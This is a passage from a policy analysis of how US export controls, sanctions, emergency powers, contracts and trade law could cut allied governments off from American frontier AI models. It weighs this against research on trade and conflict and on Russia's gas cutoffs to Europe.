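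On 18 June, Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from California, and three other House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The questions included what evidence supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk, whether other public models had the same abilities, and who in the administration decides when access returns. The members asked for answers by 26 June, but the department has not published a reply.

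In testimony in July, Kessler said that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that another part of the Commerce Department does such assessments. Asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate with its voluntary testing scheme, he replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. He evidently did not see what happened in June as a mistake to avoid repeating.

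The Remote Access Security Act, which predates the June order, would settle part of the question by letting BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items. The House passed it on 12 January by 369 votes to 22, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It was still pending in late June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

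Rozenshtein treats the House vote as a sign that current law doesn't cover remote access. That is a reasonable inference, but legislators also pass bills to remove doubt. The sponsors are targeting Chinese firms, but the bill would also help the government defend an order like the one in June, so allies have reason to watch it closely.

A BIS rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, but it concerns chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Because BIS attached the control to the physical chip and its use, it did not have to declare that remote access is an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the same rule deletes the export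 category the Biden administration had created for AI model weights. With that category gone, a private letter is the obvious tool for controlling the next model that worries officials.

The November rule also affects friendly states, including Thailand, a US treaty ally. Because advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand could end up in China, the rule requires licences for them unless the buyer is American-owned. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The Treasury secretary also received Jassy's complaint in June, so an ally that lobbies only BIS may be approaching the wrong office.

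### Sanctions and priority orders

The president can also stop the service under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad, he can forbid Americans to deal with the foreign people, companies or governments he names. Unlike the export rules, this law covers services directly. Harvard Law Review notes that US sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. The US also used the act to sanction the International Criminal Court's prosecutor.

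According to Harvard Law Review, the act is an even shakier basis than export law for the June order. Congress barred the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. But that analysis concerns a worldwide ban on one model. A sanction would fit a dispute with a particular ally much better, because it would apply to a named target and leave American customers unaffected. The president would have to declare that the threat came from the ally or its institutions. Donald Trump declared such an emergency over Canada in February 2025, because of drug smuggling, in order to impose tariffs. The Supreme Court later held that the act does not authorise tariffs, but Congress wrote it to let presidents block transactions.

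In a shortage, the US government might be able to disrupt allies' access without forbidding it, by putting its own orders first. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders for goods or services that he considers necessary for national defence, and to fill them before all others. If the Pentagon placed such an order for a large block of computing power with a cloud company during a war, the company would have to move other customers back in the queue, and under the act it would owe them no damages for doing so. An allied call centre would notice only that its model had become slow. In emergencies, the Commerce Department's rules allow the government to give a supplier as little as six hours to respond to an order.

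No order of this kind for AI computing power is publicly known. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report on their largest training runs, a requirement that Trump revoked in 2025. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the act against Anthropic, but labeled the company a supply-chain risk instead.

The act can also help allies, because the Pentagon has agreements with some friendly defence ministries that let it support their requests for priority from American suppliers. But these agreements cover defence needs, which leaves out most hospitals and benefit offices, and Washington decides whether to grant each request.

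### What the contract gives a ministry

Standard contract terms protect the supplier if a ministry loses access to its model. Amazon's customer agreement, under which many organisations buy access to models, has long allowed the company to end the agreement immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". The inclusion of requests matters because a request was enough for Anthropic to drop SK Telecom. The force majeure clause also excuses a party from obligations it cannot meet because of outside events, including government orders and embargoes.

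Cloud and AI contracts usually require the customer to obey US export law, so a cutoff can create duties for a ministry as well as for its vendor. Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that companies might have to stop their internal tools from passing requests to a restricted model and check whether foreign staff could reach it indirectly. The law firm advised customers to search their systems for every connection to the two models. A ministry with dozens of applications from different contractors could spend much of the first day finding out which were affected.

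The ministry would have little to claim in damages. Standard terms commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees, and service credits for downtime usually exclude causes outside the supplier's control. At best, the ministry might recover money paid in advance for a service it never received. Woodward and Rogoyski write that allied governments and businesses had no contractual remedy in June. The Legion case suggests the same, since the company claimed a contractual right to Fable 5 but sued the government, not Anthropic.

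Large customers can negotiate better terms. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and said it would write the commitment into their contracts. A lawsuit by the provider is one of the few things that could stop an order quickly, but Microsoft did not promise to keep the service running during the case. The promise also covers only Microsoft's cloud, so it would not have helped in June, when the order went to Anthropic.

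### Trade law and the EU's countermeasures

An allied government could complain that the United States had broken its trade commitments. Access to a hosted model is most naturally classed as a service, which would bring it under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services. But that agreement has a security exception, which lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, including in war or another emergency in international relations.

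Successive US governments have read the security exception in World Trade Organization (WTO) rules to mean that only the state taking an action can judge whether it is justified, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019, in a case about Russia blocking Ukrainian goods in transit, a panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the state was acting in good faith. In 2022, another panel rejected the US security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges because the United States had blocked their appointment, and the ruling has had no legal effect since. Even if the Appellate Body were working, a complainant would normally have to allow 60 days for consultations before asking for a panel, and panels take many months.

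Bilateral agreements can be worse for the ally. A footnote in the free trade agreement between the United States and South Korea requires a panel to accept the security exception whenever either government invokes it. South Korea's largest wireless carrier lost access to Mythos at the White House's request. If the United States invoked the exception to defend that request, a panel would have to accept it.

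The EU could also use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023 that lets it answer economic pressure with tariffs, limits on services, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on investment or intellectual property. These measures could hurt American technology companies badly. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and the member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority whether it amounts to coercion. The EU must also try talks before it retaliates. A case that used all the available time would take more than half a year to reach the first countermeasure.

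The regulation defines coercion as using trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The June order would almost certainly fall outside that definition, because Washington asked nothing of any European government. Throttling during a shortage would fall outside it too. The regulation clearly applies only in a dispute, when the supplier withholds a model to win a concession.

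Even then it would work mainly as a threat. In January 2026, when Trump threatened European countries with tariffs over Greenland, French President Emmanuel Macron called for the EU to use the instrument. Trump dropped the tariffs within days, and the EU never started the procedure. It is hard to tell how much the prospect of retaliation contributed, since markets had also fallen and Trump was talking to NATO at the time. The episode suggests that the instrument might influence a president who is still deciding, but it could not restore a service that had already stopped.

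### A government acting within hours

Of these constraints, only an American court can act as quickly as an "is informed" letter takes effect. A federal judge can temporarily suspend an order within a day or so if someone asks and the case looks strong enough. The argument that access is not an export might meet that standard, although judges tend to defer to the government when it invokes national security.

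A foreign ministry is badly placed to go to court. It would need American lawyers who already knew the case, and it would be suing the government of its main military ally during a crisis. The developer is much better placed because it has the letter and knows how the model works, but it also depends on the same officials for its next release and perhaps for government contracts. In June, Anthropic complied and negotiated, and eleven days passed before one of its customers went to court.

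## Does research on trade and conflict show that trade restrains a supplier?

If courts and trade panels are too slow to keep a model running, an ally depends on the supplier state not wanting to shut it off. Many people expect the supplier's financial interest to prevent a shutdown. Rudolph, for example, rated a US shutdown of services to Europe as a remote risk because transatlantic trade is so large.

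Montesquieu argued in 1748 that trade makes nations depend on each other and softens their manners. Kant wrote in 1795 that the spirit of commerce cannot coexist with war, and Norman Angell said shortly before the First World War that economic ties had made a war between great powers too costly to pursue. In the modern version, which political scientists call the commercial peace, leaders who care about the gains both countries get from trade will hesitate to fight because war would destroy those gains. Researchers have been testing this theory for some thirty years.

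### Trade and armed conflict

Most of the studies compare pairs of states, year by year, to see whether those that trade more have fewer militarised interstate disputes. In these disputes, one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another, and most fall far short of war. *Causes of Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 2001) uses data on nearly 10,000 pairs between 1885 and 1992. It reports that a pair in which both states depended on their mutual trade was 43 per cent less likely to have a dispute in any given year than a typical pair. That estimate accounts for distance, shared borders, the balance of power and whether the two states were allies. More democracy lowered the risk by 33 per cent, and belonging to many of the same international organisations lowered it by 24 per cent.

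Peace might also cause trade, since merchants avoid countries where their goods could end up in a war zone. Oneal and Russett therefore test whether past trade between two countries helps predict their disputes after accounting for their earlier disputes, and find that it does. They also cite an estimate that a dispute reduces trade between two countries by only about 8 per cent, a much weaker effect than trade has on disputes.

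Barbieri (1996) found nearly the opposite in *Economic Interdependence*. She used 14,341 yearly observations of pairs of states from 1870 to 1938, including 270 disputes and 14 wars. Pairs with low to moderate dependence had fewer disputes, but pairs with extensive ties had more, whether or not the two states depended on each other equally. She found no effect on wars, though 14 wars are too few to draw much of a conclusion from.

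The studies disagree partly because they measure dependence differently. Oneal and Russett compare the trade between two countries with the size of each economy. Barbieri uses the share of a country's total trade that is with one partner. A fairly closed economy that sells most of its few exports to one neighbour is very dependent by her measure but hardly dependent by theirs. The period she studies also includes the First World War, which broke out among close trading partners.

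Other critics attacked the statistics. Two countries that have just had a dispute are more likely to have another, so the yearly observations are not independent. In 1998 Nathaniel Beck and two co-authors controlled for the number of years since a pair's last dispute, and the effect of trade was no longer statistically significant. Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, re-examined both Beck's and Barbieri's challenges with data for 1950 to 1992 and concluded that trade still reduced conflict. They object to Beck's method because a long peace may itself be partly the result of trade. If so, controlling for the years of peace understates the effect of trade.

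Two later studies estimated the effects of trade on conflict and of conflict on trade together, and found that conflict reduces trade but trade does not reduce conflict. *Trade Does Promote Peace* (Hegre, Oneal and Russett, 2010) reanalysed the same data and attributed this result to omissions in both studies. One left distance out of its explanation of disputes. Neighbours trade more and also have more disputes, so omitting distance makes trade look more dangerous than it is. The other did not properly account for the size of the countries. After correcting for these omissions, the paper found that trade does reduce conflict.

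The best recent evidence avoids much of this argument. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, used the spread of air freight to isolate changes in trade that politics had not caused. Christopher Meissner, a co-author, explains the method with Philip Luck in *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq travels about 14,000 kilometres, while a plane flies under 3,000, so cheaper flights made trade between the two countries much easier. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route and gained little. Across pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014, a doubling of trade reduced the probability of military conflict by roughly 30 per cent. The opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia, gave the same result.

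The commercial peace is probably real, then, at least on average across all the world's pairs of states, but it is less clear whether trade in goods causes it. Gartzke (2007), in *The Capitalist Peace*, attributes it to economic development, free markets and similar interests between states. He argues in part that when investors can move their money freely, a leader who threatens war drives some of it away. An opponent who sees the leader accept that loss learns that the threat is serious, and the two can settle without fighting. *The capitalist peace revisited* (2012), a thesis from the University of British Columbia, found problems with missing data and with the design of Gartzke's model. In the corrected model, trade still had an effect, but swings in financial markets weakened it.

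### A refusal to sell is not a militarised dispute

None of these datasets would contain the June 2026 suspension. Nobody threatened force, so every pair of the United States and an ally would score zero for that month.

The studies also provide little evidence about allies, who rarely fight each other however much they trade. If two allies have a one in a thousand chance of a military dispute in a given year, cutting that chance by 43 per cent leaves it a little under 0.6 in a thousand, which does not help a ministry worried about losing access to its software. Oneal and Russett find that, with trade, democracy and other factors held constant, allied states are no less prone to conflict than unallied ones. If that is right, an alliance treaty does little by itself to prevent conflict, and allies stay at peace because of what usually accompanies the treaty, such as trade and democracy.

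A more serious problem is that a state can avoid war and still use supply as pressure. The theory even gives it a reason to. If a war would end trade that benefits both sides, each knows that the other wants to avoid one, and each can push harder with measures short of war. Such reasoning is one reason formal models of bargaining predict less peace than the statistics suggest. Schneider and Barbieri (1999), in *Globalization and Peace*, found that the most recent models of that time predicted that trade would have a negligible effect on conflict, and in one important case that it would make conflict worse. Gartzke's mechanism has a similar implication, since a government that wants to show it is serious without shooting needs to do something costly, such as stopping a profitable export.

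Political scientists have reported that larger trade flows make sanctions between two countries more likely, and that the United States, which imposes sanctions more often than any other country, frequently targets its allies. This is partly because a government can only interrupt trade that exists.

One part of the research does apply to AI models. Feng and colleagues find that trade makes governments less likely to see each other as strategic rivals, as well as less likely to fight. A supplier that does not see an ally as a rival has less reason to start a dispute in which it might withhold a model. That would help with quarrels between allies, but it would not have helped in June, when officials worried about the model and about China, and it would not help an ally waiting for computing power in a shortage.

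The effect of trade also depends on whether both states rely on it. The 43 per cent applies to pairs that do, and Barbieri likewise thinks peace through trade is most likely between mutually dependent partners. With access to frontier models, the dependence is heavily one-sided. Luck and Meissner concede that trade can become a weapon, citing Europe's reliance on Russian gas before 2022. They still think that cutting trade across the board makes conflict more likely, and that reducing dependence is justified only in narrow areas. AI models look like one of those areas.

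### Hirschman's question: who loses less?

Much of Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) concerns how Germany had gained influence over its smaller neighbours by becoming their main customer. Hirschman starts from the fact that any government can interrupt its trade with any other country, because it controls its borders and has authority over its own firms. Threatening to do so gives it power over a partner that would lose more from the interruption and find it harder to replace what it lost.

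Suppose an ally pays American developers $2 billion a year for access to their models, including $1 billion in profit. If Washington stopped the sales, the developers could sell most of the freed computing power to other customers and would lose only $0.2 billion. The ally's hospitals, banks and ministries would have to use weaker models and rebuild their software, which would cost $4 billion in the first year, twenty times the developers' loss. Washington could credibly threaten a cutoff to get any concession worth more than $0.2 billion, and the ally would be better off giving in to any single demand that cost it less than $4 billion.

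An ally ten times larger would pay $20 billion, of which $10 billion is profit, and would lose $40 billion in a cutoff. If the developers could resell the freed capacity as easily as before, they would lose $2 billion, and the ratio of the ally's loss to theirs would still be twenty to one. Size changes the ratio only if there are too few other customers to take up that much capacity. If the developers could recover only half of the profit, they would lose $5 billion, and the ratio would fall to eight to one. When computing power is scarce and other buyers are waiting, even a very large customer would be easy to replace.

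A good fallback helps more. If the small ally could switch to a nearly equal model and lose only $0.4 billion, its ratio would be two to one, much better than the large ally's without a fallback. The example leaves out the two countries' other trade. An ally that sells the supplier something equally hard to replace could threaten to stop selling it, so its real position would be stronger than this ratio reflects.

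*International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) puts numbers on Hirschman's idea. It measures how much pressure a country can exert by threatening to disrupt trade, and finds that governments adjust their trade to build up this power when a relationship worsens and they expect disputes. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), Liu and Yang conclude that China has outsized influence over its partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. This finding offers American allies little reassurance about AI, because measures of this kind usually rely on customs records of goods. Those records don't cover a hospital in Lyon sending questions to a server in Virginia, so such a measure would miss the power the United States gets from its advantage in AI.

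In *Beyond asymmetry*, an essay from the 1970s, Hirschman complained that his earlier book had treated dependence as fixed. The dependent country thinks about the relationship constantly, while the dominant one has many other concerns, so the weaker side often works harder to escape than the stronger side does to keep it dependent. This seems a fair description of the EU's relationship with American technology in 2026. But escaping dependence takes years, and a crisis may last only weeks.

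### Copeland on the future of the trade

Dale Copeland, a political scientist, thinks both sides of the commercial peace debate are half right. Jack Snyder's review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* describes considerable evidence for each side. Liberals say dependence on trade makes war too costly, while realists say it makes a country vulnerable and tempts it to seize what it needs. Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) argues that whether dependence leads to peace or war depends on "a state's expectations of the future trade and investment environment", as quoted in a roundtable on the book from H-Diplo, a scholarly forum. A state that expects trade to continue has a reason to keep the peace, but one that depends on trade and expects to lose it may fight while it still can. The standard example is Japan in 1941, which got most of its oil from the United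 States, faced an American embargo, and went to war before its stocks ran out.

Copeland's cases are conflicts between great powers, and in Japan's case the buyer decided to fight. American allies won't attack the United States over access to AI models. But the same reasoning can apply to the supplier, which is restrained by the business it expects to do. Past sales matter only as a guide to that. If Washington believes an ally will use American models for decades, it has a lot to lose by cutting the ally off. It has less to lose if the ally buys the same amount now but has announced that it will replace those models within three years.

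An ally that prepares for a cutoff might therefore make one slightly more likely. Economists have estimated a similar trade-off for Ukraine, which traded much less with Russia after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. *Trade in the shadow of war* (Thoenig, 2024) describes a model that combines a standard account of trade flows with a game in which governments negotiate to avoid a war, so that changes in trade alter the risk of fighting. *Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) applies this model to Russia and Ukraine. In the model, the fall in trade reduced what Ukraine stood to lose economically in a war but made war more likely.

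That probability comes from a calibrated model, and nobody can observe it directly. The stakes in AI are also different. A fallback greatly reduces the damage an ally would suffer from a cutoff and probably makes a cutoff only slightly more likely, especially as the June order did not depend on any ally's plans. The argument is still a reason not to announce a plan to leave long before an alternative exists.

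### Farrell and Newman on hubs

Hirschman and Copeland write mostly about relations between particular states, while *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) examines networks that many countries share. A bank that wants to send money abroad prefers to join the system that other banks already use, so payment networks grow around a few hubs that nearly everything passes through. Most of the important hubs are in the United States and a few other states. A state can exploit a hub if it has effective legal authority over it and the domestic institutions to use that authority. It can then gather information from the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). These effects match Chavez's distinction between American access to data and American power to stop a service.

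SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, is the best-known case. In 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks under an EU order that Washington had pushed for. In 2018 it disconnected Iranian banks again, although European governments opposed the new American sanctions. Those governments could not keep the service open for a purpose that Washington rejected, even though the company was based in Europe.

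The June order fits this account, because Washington had legal authority over the developer and BIS had a quick procedure for using it. The same authority applies to the other leading American developers, so they are part of the chokepoint too.

Switching AI models is easier than switching payment systems, however, because a hospital can change models on its own, while a bank needs a system that other banks use too. Frontier models come from a few places mainly because they are so expensive to train, so a single good competitor outside American law would weaken the chokepoint much faster than a rival payment system could weaken SWIFT. A government that knows this has some reason to use its power sparingly, but it might also decide to use that power before losing it.

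### Do friends get threatened less?

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, addresses allies more directly than the others do. In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner 1998) and his book *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999), he argues that the sender, the state that threatens or imposes a sanction, and the target both think ahead to their next dispute. If they are adversaries, the target expects the sender to use any concession against it later, so it holds out even at a high economic cost. The sender will accept some losses to weaken an adversary.

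A sender gains nothing from weakening a friend, so it threatens one only if carrying out the threat would hurt the sender very little and the friend a lot. The friend expects few future quarrels and isn't afraid of setting a precedent, so it weighs the demand against the damage and often gives in. The paradox is that governments often sanction their enemies and get little for it, but get a lot on the rare occasions when they threaten their friends. In the example above, the supplier would lose $0.2 billion and the ally $4 billion, which almost perfectly meets Drezner's condition for threatening a friend.

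One of Drezner's case studies is American pressure on the two Koreas over nuclear weapons. In the 1970s South Korea, an ally, gave up a plan to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium. North Korea, an adversary, froze its programme in 1994 only in return for a large package of inducements. He also studied Russia's dealings with the other 14 former Soviet states in the 1990s. Hillebrand and Bervoets (2013), in *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox*, judge that his model explained quite well how much Russia demanded of those states and how far they complied.

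Researchers using other data have found much less support for it. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) lists conflicting earlier findings. Several studies, including Drezner's own, found that sanctions against allies succeed more often. Two found no effect, and two found that American sanctions against allies succeed less often.

Bapat and colleagues suspected that results depended on which other factors each researcher had included. They took 888 cases from 1971 to 2000 in which a state threatened or imposed sanctions, and 18 factors that might explain success. They ran a regression for every possible combination of the 18 factors, 262,143 in all. If a factor keeps the same sign and significance in nearly all of them, the result does not depend on the choice of model.

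Neither an alliance nor a long rivalry between sender and target had a systematic effect on success. Two factors mattered in almost every model: whether the sanctions would impose severe costs on the target, and whether the sender worked through an international institution. The cost to the sender made no consistent difference. The target's dependence on trade with the sender made sanctions more likely to succeed once they were in place, but its effect on the success of threats alone was ambiguous.

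These results count against the second half of Drezner's paradox, that friends concede more because they are friends. Allies may sometimes give way simply because the supplier chose a measure that hurt them badly. The first half of the paradox is that senders threaten friends less often. Reports that the United States frequently sanctions its allies are at least in tension with this, though the United States also has far more trade to interrupt with allies than with enemies.

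Like the data on military disputes, this dataset would leave out the June order. It counts a restriction as a sanction only if the sender is trying to make the target change its policy, and Washington asked nothing of any ally in June. The removal of SK Telecom from the Mythos programme would probably not count either. Drezner's theory is about coercion, so it does not cover a supplier that stops deliveries out of fear or because it wants the goods itself.

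### What each theory predicts

Energy embargoes, export bans and sanctions on allies have a much longer record than AI does, and the theories disagree about them enough that this record can help us choose between the theories. The predictions in this table are adapted from the theories to cover supply, and none of the researchers had AI models in mind.

| Theory | What the supplier state does | What the allied buyer experiences |
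|---|---|---|
| Commercial peace | Avoids cutting off partners whose trade it depends on, and restores supply soon if it does | Large customers keep access even during quarrels, and small ones are at greater risk |
| Hirschman | Uses supply as pressure where its own loss is small and the buyer has no substitute | Size protects only if the supplier cannot find other customers, and a substitute protects a buyer of any size |
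| Copeland | Holds back while it expects the trade to last, and acts once it thinks the buyer is leaving anyway | Cutoffs come after relations have already soured, with some warning |
| Farrell and Newman | Uses its control of a hub whenever the law and its agencies allow, with little regard to who the customers are | Allies lose access along with the intended targets, and changing vendors under the same law does not help |
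| Drezner | Seldom threatens a friend, and then only when the threat is cheap for it and painful for the friend | The friend usually concedes, often before supply stops |

If suppliers have cut off large customers about as readily as small ones, that casts doubt on the commercial peace, the theory that trade discourages conflict, at least as a guide to supply. Copeland's version could still hold if most of the cutoffs came after the buyer had started looking for other suppliers. Support for Farrell and Newman's account would have to come from cases in which measures aimed at someone else harmed allies.

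Drezner's prediction is the hardest to check, because an ally that gives in at the first private warning never loses its supply, and the episode may leave no public trace. Bapat and colleagues think that much of what matters in sanctions happens at the threat stage, before any trade stops. A list of actual cutoffs will therefore tend to undercount pressure on allies, and will miss the cases where it worked best.

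## What do energy cutoffs show about large customers?

Energy has a much longer record of supply cutoffs than AI. The best-documented case is Russian gas. Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, stopped selling to the customers who provided most of its export income, after supplying them for decades.

### Half a century of steady gas

The Soviet Union began piping gas to Austria in 1968 and to West Germany in 1973. According to a 2025 Moscow Times report on Gazprom's exports, Europe received 6.8 billion cubic metres (bcm) in 1973, 54.8 in 1980 and 170 to 180 in the peak years of 2018 and 2019. Deliveries continued through the invasion of Afghanistan, American sanctions on a new Siberian pipeline, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the annexation of Crimea.

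At the peak, Europe bought roughly 80 per cent of the gas Gazprom sold outside the former Soviet Union. The gas came from fields in Western Siberia that had no pipeline to another market of that size, so Gazprom could not sell it elsewhere. Germany bought more than half its gas from Russia and had no terminal for importing gas by ship as liquefied natural gas (LNG). Many German politicians and executives concluded that a supplier so dependent on its customers would never cut them off.

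Moscow had little to gain from stopping the gas in those decades, so its conduct then was poor evidence of what it would do during a war in which its customers were arming the other side.

### Two January stops in Ukraine

Ukraine bought Russian gas and also carried about four-fifths of the gas Russia sold to the rest of Europe. In January 2006 Gazprom demanded more than four times the old price from Ukraine. When Ukraine refused, Gazprom cut the flow by Ukraine's share. Ukraine went on taking gas from the pipes, and Austria, Hungary and other countries further along them lost a third or more of their Russian supply for a day or two. The two sides reached a deal on 4 January.

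The second dispute was worse. Gazprom stopped selling gas to Ukraine on 1 January 2009, and by 7 January no Russian gas was crossing the country. Each side blamed the other. Bulgaria and Slovakia, which had few other sources, shut factories in freezing weather before deliveries resumed on 20 January. Gazprom lost more than a billion dollars in sales. Western European countries with full storage and other pipelines got through the cutoff fairly easily.

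Bulgaria lost its gas because of a payment dispute between Gazprom and Ukraine, although Gazprom wanted nothing from Bulgaria. How badly a country suffered depended on whether it had a second supply route, not on how valuable a customer it was to Gazprom. Farrell and Newman's account of hubs would predict this kind of accidental harm to bystanders. The June 2026 suspension affected hospitals in much the same way, although it was aimed at foreign spies.

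The EU responded by requiring its members to prepare for the loss of their largest supply route and to make more pipelines run in both directions. Germany and Gazprom also built Nord Stream 1, a pipeline under the Baltic Sea that opened in 2011 and bypassed Ukraine. This protected Germany from disputes between Russia and Ukraine but left it more exposed to a dispute with Russia. Hosting an American model in a domestic data centre likewise leaves a country exposed to a dispute with the United States.

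### The squeeze of 2021

In the next interruption, in the summer of 2021, Gazprom delivered what its long-term contracts required but sold little beyond that, and pipeline flows fell almost 20 per cent below their usual level. Gazprom also controlled several storage sites in Europe and left the largest in Germany, Rehden, almost empty. The wholesale gas price rose from under €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of the year to nearly €150 in December (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann 2023, *The Power of Substitution*).

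Moll and colleagues think Gazprom reduced gas flows on purpose. At the time, commentators offered technical, commercial and legal explanations, and some were plausible, since Russia was also refilling its own storage after a cold winter. Putin said publicly that more gas could flow as soon as Germany approved Nord Stream 2, a second Baltic pipeline, which suggests the aim was to get the pipeline approved. But few people noticed the reduction, partly because data on gas flows were hard to get, and governments felt little urgency. If an ally's AI service slowed during a shortage, the ally could also struggle to prove that the slowdown was deliberate.

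### The stops of 2022

On 31 March 2022, five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Putin signed a decree on how foreign buyers had to pay for gas. They had to open accounts at Gazprombank and pay in two steps, with a conversion into roubles, according to *Russia halts gas supplies to Poland and Bulgaria* (2022) by OSW, a Polish state-funded think tank. Many buyers considered this a breach of contract, and the European Commission warned that it would violate sanctions. Gazprom then began stopping deliveries. The dates below come partly from ANSA's *The gas war between Russia and the West* (2022), and the figures for Poland and Bulgaria come from Enerdata's *Russia's Gazprom halts gas supplies to Poland and Bulgaria*.

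| Stop in 2022 | Customer | Reason Gazprom gave | The customer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April | Poland | Refusal to pay in roubles | Its contract covered about 50 per cent of its demand and ended that year |
| 27 April | Bulgaria | Refusal to pay in roubles | Russian gas covered about 90 per cent of its demand, and its contract ended that year |
| 21 May | Finland | Refusal to pay in roubles | It had just applied to join NATO |
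| 31 May and 1 June | Netherlands and Denmark | Refusal to pay in roubles | Both had other sources of gas |
| Mid-June to 31 August | Germany, through Nord Stream 1 | Turbine repairs, then an oil leak | It was Gazprom's largest customer, and its flow fell to 40 per cent, then 20, then nothing |
| 30 July | Latvia | Breach of contract terms | It had just voted to ban Russian gas from 2023 |

The gas price peaked above €300 in late August, more than fifteen times its level at the start of 2021. On 26 September explosions destroyed both lines of Nord Stream 1. *Farewell to Europe*, an OSW paper by Rudnik, puts Gazprom's exports to Europe at 148.2 bcm in 2021, 63.6 bcm in 2022 and 28.2 bcm in 2023. In 2025, after Ukraine ended the transit of Russian gas, exports were 18 bcm.

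Germany lost its gas four months after Poland did, so its size may have delayed the cutoff. But Hungary, a much smaller customer whose government opposed many of the EU's measures against Russia, kept its supply throughout. Moll and colleagues think Moscow was trying to divide the Europeans by cutting off some while offering Germany gas through Nord Stream 2. If they are right, Germany's importance made cutting off its gas Moscow's most valuable threat, which Moscow did not carry out until shortly before winter.

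Copeland argues that suppliers act once they expect to lose the trade anyway, which fits several of these cutoffs. Poland, Bulgaria and Latvia were already giving up Russian gas, and in March 2022 the European Commission had proposed cutting imports of it by two-thirds within the year. By summer Moscow had few future European sales left to protect. The argument fits 2021 less well, because Germany was then about to buy more.

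### What the stops cost Gazprom

Gazprom's gas cutoffs made money at first. OSW's *Gazprom in 2022* (2023) reports that the company's exports outside the former Soviet Union fell by 45 per cent that year, but high prices gave it a record net profit of more than 2.5 trillion roubles in the first half. It paid the Russian state five trillion roubles over the year, up from 3.31 trillion in 2021, partly because the government imposed a special tax.

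Gazprom's losses came later, when prices fell and its customers did not return. It lost 629 billion roubles in 2023, its first annual loss since 1999, as foreign sales fell from 7.3 trillion roubles to 2.9 trillion, according to OSW's *Gazprom in 2023* (2024). China has replaced Europe as its largest export market but bought only 38.8 bcm in 2025, paying $248 per thousand cubic metres while other foreign customers paid an average of $401. By July 2026 Gazprom's share price was below its 2008 financial crisis low, according to The Moscow Times' *Gazprom’s Shares Sink to Record Low* (2026). The company was worth just over 2 trillion roubles, less than it had earned in six months of 2022.

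The stop was against Gazprom's financial interests, but Rudnik calls it a political decision by the Kremlin. The theory that trade restrains governments assumes that whoever decides on a cutoff will bear the loss. In this case, the government collected extra revenue in the first year, and the company bore most of the damage afterwards. If the White House ordered American developers to stop serving an ally, the loss would also fall on the companies, at least at first, though private shareholders can complain more freely than Gazprom's managers could.

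### Germany's forecasts and what happened

In March 2022 Germans were arguing about whether to stop buying Russian gas. Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) estimated in *What if?* that doing without Russian energy would cost Germany 0.5 to 3 per cent of GDP in the short run. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 per cent. The head of the chemicals company BASF asked whether Germans wanted to destroy their entire economy, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models.

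The two camps disagreed mainly about substitution, meaning how far firms and households could replace gas with other things. Moll and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Let *g* be the gas supply as a fraction of its old level, *α* the share of gas in national spending (about 1 per cent in Germany), and *σ* the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other inputs can replace gas. If the other inputs stay the same, output as a fraction of its old level is

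$$\frac{Y}{Y_0}=\left(\alpha\, g^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+1-\alpha\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

If *σ* is zero, every product needs a fixed amount of gas, and losing 20 per cent of the gas means losing 20 per cent of output, however little the gas used to cost. If *σ* is 0.05, which is still very low, the exponent on *g* becomes −19, and 0.8 to the power −19 is about 69. The bracket is then 0.01 × 69 + 0.99, or 1.68. Raising that to the power −1/19 gives 0.973, so output falls by 2.7 per cent.

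Moll and colleagues point out that substitution is easier for a whole economy than for a single plant. BASF could not make ammonia without gas, but it cut production in Germany, made more at its plants abroad and bought some from others. Substitution also gets easier with time. Nobody can convert a glass furnace from gas to oil overnight, but at least one German firm did so later.

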